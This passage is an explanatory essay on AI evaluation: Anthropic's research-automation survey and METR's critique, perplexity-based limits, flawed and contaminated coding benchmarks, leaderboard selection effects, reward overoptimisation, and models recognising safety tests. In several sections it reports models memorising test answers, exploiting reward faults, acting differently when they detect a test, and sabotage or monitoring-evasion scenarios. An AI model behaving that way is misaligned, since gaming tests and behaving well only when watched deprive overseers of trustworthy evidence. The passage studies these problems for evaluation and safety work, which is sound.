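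Following up the odd answers was sensible, but the system card describes no similar follow-up with the 11 who said no, some of whom may also have misread the question. Double-checking only the unwelcome answers tends to bias the result toward the one the company wants.

The survey was also small. If the 16 had been a random sample, the original five yeses would have been compatible with anywhere from about 11% to 59% of technical staff agreeing. Even if a sixth of all staff would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would include no yeses about one time in 20. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yeses would count as crossing the threshold, though it says it would have expected many.

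Besides the survey, Anthropic looked at how its developers were using the model and found a significant number of real tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Staff explained their doubts by saying that the model struggled to change a plan when it learned something new and lost track of context in large codebases.

Whether the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold made less practical difference because Anthropic took most of the precautions anyway. The model already had the security that AI R&D-4 required. The company also wrote a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, to the standard required for a model past the threshold. It published the report on 10 February, shortly after the release. Anthropic had promised such reports so that complying with the policy would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments"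 of what a model could do.

### METR's review

In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. That argument also relied on a staff survey, apparently the same one. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

METR objected to the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Because the cut-off was "more likely than not", someone who put the chance at 45% would give the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. If all 16 employees had put it at 45%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16, even though few people would find a 45% chance reassuring. METR added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate estimates from surveys of this kind.

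METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. That was one of 16 answers, or about 6% of the sample. The effect on the arithmetic matters less than what the mistake suggests about how carefully anyone had checked evidence the argument relied on.

METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic's argument addressed only whether the model could fully replace a researcher, when AI could speed up research a great deal, and so add to the danger, long before it replaced anyone. The survey in the system card gave weak evidence of such a speedup. The median employee estimated that Opus 4.6 had made them 100% more productive, and the estimates ranged from 30% to 700%. These figures may well be too high, for the reasons METR gave, but if Anthropic trusts its staff's judgement about whether the model could replace a researcher, it can't easily ignore their estimates of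 how much it speeds up their work.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone, but that more evidence had appeared since the release. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any key area of research. METR (2026) similarly agreed with the sabotage report's conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

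So the conclusion was probably right, but some of the best evidence for it came from the model's record after release, which Anthropic did not have when it decided to release the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that its findings do not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

### When an opinion counts as evidence

This doesn't mean Anthropic should have gone back to its automated tests, which had stopped working. Some questions about a model can only be answered by people who have used it, and how useful their answers are depends on how the company collects them.

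Respondents' independence matters most. Employees should answer before they see the test scores or hear what their colleagues think, and a follow-up should cover all the answers or a random selection of them. Some respondents should have nothing to gain from the release. Anthropic's respondents worked for the company that wanted to launch the model. They could still have answered honestly, and some may have been more worried than an outsider would be, but they share an employer, much of their information and probably some blind spots.

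A larger sample reduces the effect of individual mistakes but not of shared ones, just as adding papers to a citation formula does not correct a bias against a whole topic. The choice of respondents also matters. Anthropic had previously surveyed its heaviest users, but this time it deliberately included people in a wider range of jobs. The wider sample gave a fairer picture of the work the model would have to take over, but it may have included people who knew the model less well.

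Reasons should be recorded with the verdicts and be as specific as the warnings OpenAI would need from its testers. For example, the prediction "It loses track of context in large codebases" can be tested on the next version. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no would also have addressed much of METR's complaint about coarse answers.

Outside review comes last in the process, but its findings can affect any earlier step. METR found the miscounted answer because Anthropic gave it non-public material. If the review had come before the release, Anthropic could have repeated the survey with better questions.

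### From thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic has since changed the policy as well as the tests. Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy moved away from fixed thresholds and towards regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models. The report that METR reviewed was one of these. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the August 2026 report, which covers models acting on their own, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. For each danger, the report sets out what the models can do, how they behave, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It also estimates how much Anthropic's models add to the risk that other companies already create.

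Anthropic used to ask whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and the answer determined the safeguards. It now asks whether the overall remaining risk is acceptable. A model that could do a researcher's job might pass if it behaved well and the company supervised it closely, while a weaker model might not pass if the company let it work unsupervised on important systems.

The argument for this discretion is that the old thresholds were a poor guide by the time models reached them. Companies chose them in advance, when they had to guess which short tasks would represent a whole job. Companies could also change them. In one trial, biologists used a model to help them write a difficult laboratory protocol, and Anthropic counted their critical failures. It originally said that fewer than 4.5 failures out of 18 would be an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it changed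 this to fewer than 1.8, which is harder for a model to reach. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, above both thresholds, so the change didn't affect the decision. The revision may also have been correct. But a company that can revise a threshold as its models approach it already has a good deal of discretion, and with a risk report it at least has to explain how it used that discretion.

A report can also include evidence that can't be reduced to a pass mark. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an index that combines many test results to check whether its models were improving faster than before. According to an online summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, improvement had accelerated, and Anthropic attributed this to advances by its human researchers, not to AI speeding up the work. Most of the tests in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its position on the index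 uncertain.

The same example shows that discretion is a problem because outsiders cannot easily check it. Anyone could see that 0.6124 was more than 0.6, and Anthropic could not explain it away. But the cause of a bend in a line is debatable, and the company arguing about it also profits from the release. A promise to hold back a model whenever the risk seems too high resembles the unenforceable bonus promises that Baker and colleagues studied, because nobody can prove that the company has broken it.

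It therefore matters a great deal whether anyone outside the company checks the judgement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, can ask for an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it did not ask for one in August and thinks it should next time, which is hard to dispute after METR's findings on the February report.

### A limit based on perplexity

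OpenAI has proposed a threshold that models might not outgrow so quickly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising measure.

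Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The formula uses only the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose the passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

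The idea came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who set it out eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki reported that the logarithm of perplexity, measured on OpenAI's own code, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further dramatic new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the next abilities would appear at about 2.

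Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, appeals to Pachocki because it has lasted. GPT-4 had largely saturated the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but researchers can still compare all three models by perplexity. It may not last forever, because some text is impossible to predict. This sets a floor on perplexity, and nobody knows where it is. As models approach it, small improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability.

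A shared limit also needs a rule for when companies may go past it. Pachocki would make them wait until they had much better ways to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, points out that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

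### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity, whose logarithm researchers often call "loss".

First, loss misses much of what makes models capable. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out everything the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the index it had used for Mythos Preview. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the numbers.

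| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. ChatGPT's users would have said that the models themselves improved noticeably. Loss did reflect the more recent surge in capability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early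 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with very low loss is sure to be capable, but one with higher loss may be just as capable after reinforcement learning. Loss therefore can't rule out a dangerous ability, as a safety threshold is meant to do.

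Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the argument that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost. Loss has been a reliable measure so far partly because researchers used it for diagnosis and had no reason to want a bad result, but a limit would give them one. Kaplan cited Goodhart's law, which applies here to people trying to make a score worse rather than better.

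The third drawback is that if companies agreed to restrain only pretraining, they would put more work into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also notes that Anthropic's larger pretrained models have done better on its automated tests for misbehaviour. Scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. But Kaplan acknowledges that larger models may also be better at recognising a test and behaving well during it.

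The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity leaves out progress made after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and OpenAI never proposed using it alone. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model's overall ability, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

These additions raise the same difficulties Anthropic had with Opus 4.6. An overall score needs tests that the best models can't yet pass, and a test of evasion rules out danger only while models fail it. Estimates of research speed depend partly on opinion, as the staff survey showed. Kaplan also suggests placing independent auditors inside the companies to verify the figures. Perplexity would need auditing too, because each company measures it on private data and in its own units, so rivals can't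 check the result.

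## Public AI leaderboards and the retirement of a coding benchmark

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can give to any model, so outsiders can compare the scores, which they can't do with perplexity measured on private data. A leaderboard ranks the models by score. But companies want to rank first, and public tasks can end up in their training data. SWE-bench Verified was the standard programming benchmark for about 18 months. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped endorsing it in February 2026.

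### A task and its hidden tests

The original SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering) came out in 2023. Each task is based on a fault that a user reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. The changed code must then pass two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the fault is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the programmer's fix, and checks that the model hasn't broken anything else.

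This design is weak because programmers wrote the tests to check their own repair, not every possible one. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a user complained that a program ignored a setting. The hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording that the programmers had settled on in a discussion the model never saw.

OpenAI paid 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. Three people looked at each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks checked. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the checking had probably removed many nearly impossible tasks.

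### Why the score mattered

OpenAI used the benchmark as one of several signs of whether a model could do risky things without human help, so the score had some bearing on release decisions. The scores soon mattered commercially too, and Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes how they spread through launch announcements, sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI. A survey of 100 chief information officers found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, without knowing that some of the tasks may have been in its training data.

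### What the audit found

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or flaws in the benchmark. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws.

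| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests look for a function with a particular name that the task never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The tests check repairs to three faults, but the task describes only one |
| Other problems | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI rechecked, which it had picked because a strong model often failed them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true number may be higher, since nobody rechecked the other 362. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, which would explain why progress had slowed at 80.9%.

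Some models did pass flawed tasks, though, which is how OpenAI first noticed contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only" that the task didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software.

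OpenAI then had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions word for word. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and had people read the clearest cases. This is good evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the answers, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points that had added to their scores.

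The two faults make each other worse, because a narrow test fails a good programmer who picks a different function name but passes a model that has memorized the required one. Suppose two models each solve 404 of the 500 tasks, a score of 80.8%. The first solves none of the 82 flawed tasks, so it solves 97% of the sound ones. The second solves 31 of the flawed tasks from memory, so it solves only 89% of the sound ones.

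Passing the tests also doesn't mean that a repair is good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs and said whether they would accept them. They also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of those. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers' approval rate for the AI repairs was still about 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores. Four reviewers is a small number, but they know the code and would have to maintain the repairs they accepted.

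### When to stop using a benchmark

OpenAI could have acted sooner. It had warned at launch that models had probably seen some of the tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, had found faulty tasks among the 85 that none of the top five systems could solve. But the flaws mattered less when scores were low. A model scoring 33.2% failed 334 tasks, and flawed tests could account for at most a quarter of those failures. A model scoring 80.9% failed about 96, so flawed tests could account for most of its failures. A benchmark therefore needs a new audit as scores approach the top, even if the tasks haven't changed.

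OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark made from similar material. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In April 2026, according to Ganhotra, OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's score with an asterisked note that labs had noticed signs of memorisation. On 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, less than five months after making it. The company estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

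If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken ones scores 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, and the model may have guessed or remembered the answers to others. The retirement came too late, because OpenAI could have had engineers check 100 random tasks before it told other developers to switch, and they would have found about 30 broken ones.

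Older benchmarks have lasted longer despite similar evidence. In 2024 researchers found that models did much better on problems from HumanEval and MBPP, two widely cited coding tests, when the problems resembled text in the models' training data. SWE-bench Verified is also still in use, because OpenAI could only withdraw its own support. Anthropic included scores on it in the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 and added in a footnote that its checks had flagged some problems as possibly memorised. Epoch AI still lists results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page under the label "Flawed".

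Keeping an old benchmark with a warning label is reasonable for diagnostic use, since researchers can still compare new models with old ones.

### The same model, different scores

Even a sound benchmark gives different results depending on how people run it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching only the scaffold, the software around the model, changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The best score had risen by only six points in the six months before OpenAI's audit, so a change of scaffold can be mistaken for about a year of progress at that rate.

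Smaller choices also affect scores. When Epoch AI ran a test of 198 science questions with different instructions and settings, one model's average ranged from 74% to 80%, though with so few questions, chance alone could produce that range. Some companies that host models for others also cut answers short or returned errors, which lowered the scores. Epoch AI suggests using one standard scaffold to compare models and the best available product to find out what a model can do. A safety test needs to measure what a model can do, because people who misuse it won't limit themselves to the standard scaffold.

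A high score can also come from a fault in the grading. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated auditing tool that found at least one major flaw in each of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, and got near-perfect scores on benchmarks without trying to solve any tasks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the Berkeley researchers had already reported scores of 100% on six of eight benchmarks in April. These results don't mean that the models on those leaderboards cheated, but someone has to check how a model got its score. Many of the flaws can be fixed. Where a benchmark's basic design was sound, three rounds of finding and patching flaws left fewer than 10% of tasks open to such tricks.

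### Llama 4 and the chat leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, much like a chess rating. Because users judge the answers, there are no fixed answers for a model to memorise.

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, a company executive advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which wasn't the version Meta released (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a custom model tuned to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).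 Differences between neighbouring models were often tiny, so the rank exaggerates the drop, but a buyer who chose Llama 4 for its advertised rating would still have got a different model from the one that earned it.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Google had tested ten between January and March, and academic labs had tested none. A company could see the results for every version and publish only the best. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor of these companies, and disclosed this in the paper.

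### How picking the best version inflates a score

If a company tests several equally good versions of a model, their ratings will still differ by luck, because each rating is based on a limited number of votes. After 1,000 votes, the typical error in a model's win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. When a model wins about half its votes, each percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points, so the typical rating error is about 11 points. After 3,000 votes, it is about six points.

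If the company publishes only the highest rating, it will on average overstate the model by this much:

| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

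### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. That is true, but a company exploits that margin when it picks the best of many scores. The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assume the versions differ, and estimated about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. The table's figure of 14 is close to LMArena's.

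*Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, separates luck from real differences between versions and argues that helping a company find a better version is part of a benchmark's job. This is fair as long as "better" means more than winning votes. A company that repeatedly redesigns a model and keeps whichever version voters like most has made the rating a training target, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o that same month showed that people will vote for flattering responses.

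LMArena also denied favouring big companies. It said its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. In an earlier reply, it had stressed that it published scores only for models that companies released. That reply disappointed Willison, because a company can still test dozens of versions, release the one that scores best and say nothing about the rest.

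New votes are the best way to correct for luck. If a company picks the highest-rated of 27 versions after 1,000 votes each, that version's rating is about 22 points too high on average. After 2,000 more votes, the average error falls to about seven points if the old votes still count, and to zero if they don't. LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

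Arena's rules are now stricter. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Arena treats scores from before a release as preliminary until it has enough new votes. It also lists the models it has retired and records scoring changes in a public *Leaderboard Changelog*. But it rejected the main recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, to publish every score. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still lets companies test several versions and gives them the results privately, so readers can't tell whether a model was the first attempt or the best of 27.

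### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of these criticisms but still thinks benchmarks have worked. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians said to lock test data away, but researchers put it on the internet and competed on it for years, and the field advanced anyway. ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, guided real improvements for nearly a decade.

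His explanation is that rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht's team collected new photographs and retested old models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Hardt and a colleague later built ImageNot, a collection of images meant to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that six well-known methods showed gains similar to those on ImageNet when researchers trained them on ImageNot. A researcher who had used ImageNet to choose between methods would have chosen well, even though the accuracy figures were too high.

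Rankings on one test don't always match rankings on another. In Texas, schools' averages on the state maths test were almost unrelated to their averages on a second test. One likely reason the Texas results differed from the ImageNet results is that some schools had drilled their pupils for the state test more than others, whereas the ImageNet models had all learned from the same photographs.

Language models are more like the schools, as Hardt recognises. They learn from huge collections of internet text, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it resembles the test. A weaker model may score higher because it trained on more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice material just before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models' rankings on two maths tests agreed more closely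 after the models were prepared equally in a similar way. Hardt also points out that when a leaderboard combines many tests, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

A reliable ranking is enough for some purposes but not others. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo compares a benchmark to a compass, which helps developers see whether they are improving, and says that a certificate of readiness needs much stronger evidence. Wrongly certifying a model is worse than misreading a benchmark during development, because it can harm users rather than just waste some training. A company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release also needs to know what the model can do, which its rank doesn't show.

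### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. Each score would come with a record of who checked the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the developers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part. On SWE-bench Verified, a second score that excluded the 82 flawed tasks would have separated the two models that both scored 80.8%.

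OpenAI's audits fall short of this because the company published its findings but not its verdict on each task. Ganhotra would also apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a private coding test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, without saying what was in the test or who had checked it.

Arena's case suggests reporting the number of versions a company tested alongside its score, and Epoch AI's results suggest reporting the scaffold and settings too. Neither disclosure would reveal any test questions. Publishing the unstated requirements is harder because it could give away answers on a private benchmark. An outside auditor could instead read the private tasks and publish only the number of flawed ones.

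## Training a model on the tests meant to check it

Developers usually try to keep the answers to a coding benchmark out of a model's training data, but they have a reason to train on a test of the model's behavior. If the test shows that a model deceives users, the obvious remedy is to train the model until it passes. Passing is then weaker evidence that the model is honest, because it may only have learned to pass this test.

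### Discarding a model or training it to pass

AI researchers call a model aligned if it reliably tries to do what its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it doesn't. In a thought experiment from 2025, a company has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only one idea in ten works. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass the test. Suppose the company tries 1,000 ideas.

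| What the company does with a model that fails | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards it and tries another idea | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Trains it until it passes | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Under the first policy, the chance that a passing model is aligned is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%, because the test has removed 810 of the 900 misaligned models. Under the second, every model eventually passes, so the chance stays at the original 10%.

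Someone looking for a French speaker could stop strangers in the street and ask them to translate a sentence. Most of those who managed it would speak French. If the same person instead put the sentence on a poster and offered a prize for translating it, people who don't speak French could win by looking up the translation on their phones.

The example uses optimistic numbers. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, discarding the failures raises the chance that a remaining model is aligned from 1% to 2%. Using seven such tests would raise it to about 56%, but only if their mistakes were independent.

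The example also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, which may be wrong. Most ideas will work if alignment turns out to be easy, and hardly any will if it is very hard. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 10% if one earlier model failed and to about 1% if two did, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas works. As with the Arena ratings, readers need to know how many attempts came before the one that passed.

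In practice, developers do something between discarding models that fail a test and training models on it. They use earlier results to choose what to try next, and they usually want the highest possible score rather than just a pass. This gradually turns the score into a training target, even if the test itself never appears in training. The damage is often smaller than from training on the test directly, as the lasting ImageNet rankings suggest.

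### Pushing a reward too far

Training on a flawed measure can help at first and do harm later. This seemed to happen with user approval in the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI never published the measurements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already measured the effect in a controlled setting, using reward models. These models learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer and then score answers during training.

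Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the smaller models, and used the large one to check the results. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the score from the large one rose for a while and then fell.

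One way to push the answers is to have the language model write *n* answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the true gain in quality followed a simple formula:

gain = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

*d* measures how far the selected answers differ from the model's ordinary ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Quality peaks when *d* is α ÷ 2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The results below use the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

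| Answers to choose from | Distance (*d*) | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Choosing the best of 22,000 answers is then hardly better than choosing the best of six, although the reward model gives the winner a much higher score. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula.

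The fall suggests that selection was favoring kinds of answer that the reward model consistently overrated. Random error alone would have made the true gain smaller than the gain in score, but more selection would never have made the answers worse.

Larger reward models and more preference data both helped. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

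*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a formula that accounts for how much preference data the reward model was trained on, and it fitted their experiments closely. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that larger reward models give better results, but that more capable AI agents often exploit faults in a reward. More capable models can therefore offset some of the benefit of better measures, and nobody has shown which will improve faster.

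A measure can also work well as a test but poorly as a training target. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models that reason before giving a verdict with ones that give only the verdict. The reasoning models were more accurate on a fixed set of examples, but models trained on their verdicts usually turned out worse. Reward models from partway through their own training sometimes worked better than finished ones. Developers therefore can't assume that an accurate behavioural test will make a good training target.

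### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. People nearly always know when they are taking a test, and schools accept this because they want to know what pupils can do at their best. But a developer testing for honesty wants to know how the model behaves when nobody seems to be checking.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, referred to being tested much more often than earlier Claude models. Two outside groups tested early versions. In the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, the model commented without prompting that it was in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found unmistakable references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo could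 not rule out that the model deceived so rarely partly because it recognized the tests.

These figures count what the model writes. The institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separately measures how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked to. On that measure, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models. It had apparently not become better at spotting tests, but it raised the possibility of being tested more often while it worked.

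The model's awareness of being tested grew during training, both in what it wrote and in its internal activity. Anthropic suspects this is linked to its safety training, which had expanded to cover behaviour broadly similar to what some of the tests measured. If so, training on material like the tests made the tests easier for the model to recognise.

To measure how much this affected the results, Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with fake or fictional content while the model worked. On 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, Sonnet 4.5 normally took no misaligned actions. With some patterns suppressed, it took them in up to 8–9% of scenarios, compared with about 11% for Sonnet 4. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the rate rose from zero to a few per cent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes,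 it stayed at zero.

At worst, awareness could explain most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 on the first test, but very little of it on the second. The scenarios in the first test closely resembled Anthropic's training scenarios, which fits its suspicion, although three tests are too few to be sure. Most of the patterns Anthropic suppressed had a smaller effect than the worst one. Suppressing them may also have impaired the model's reasoning, but disturbing random patterns just as strongly led to no misaligned actions. Anthropic concluded that the improvement was partly real and partly due to awareness.

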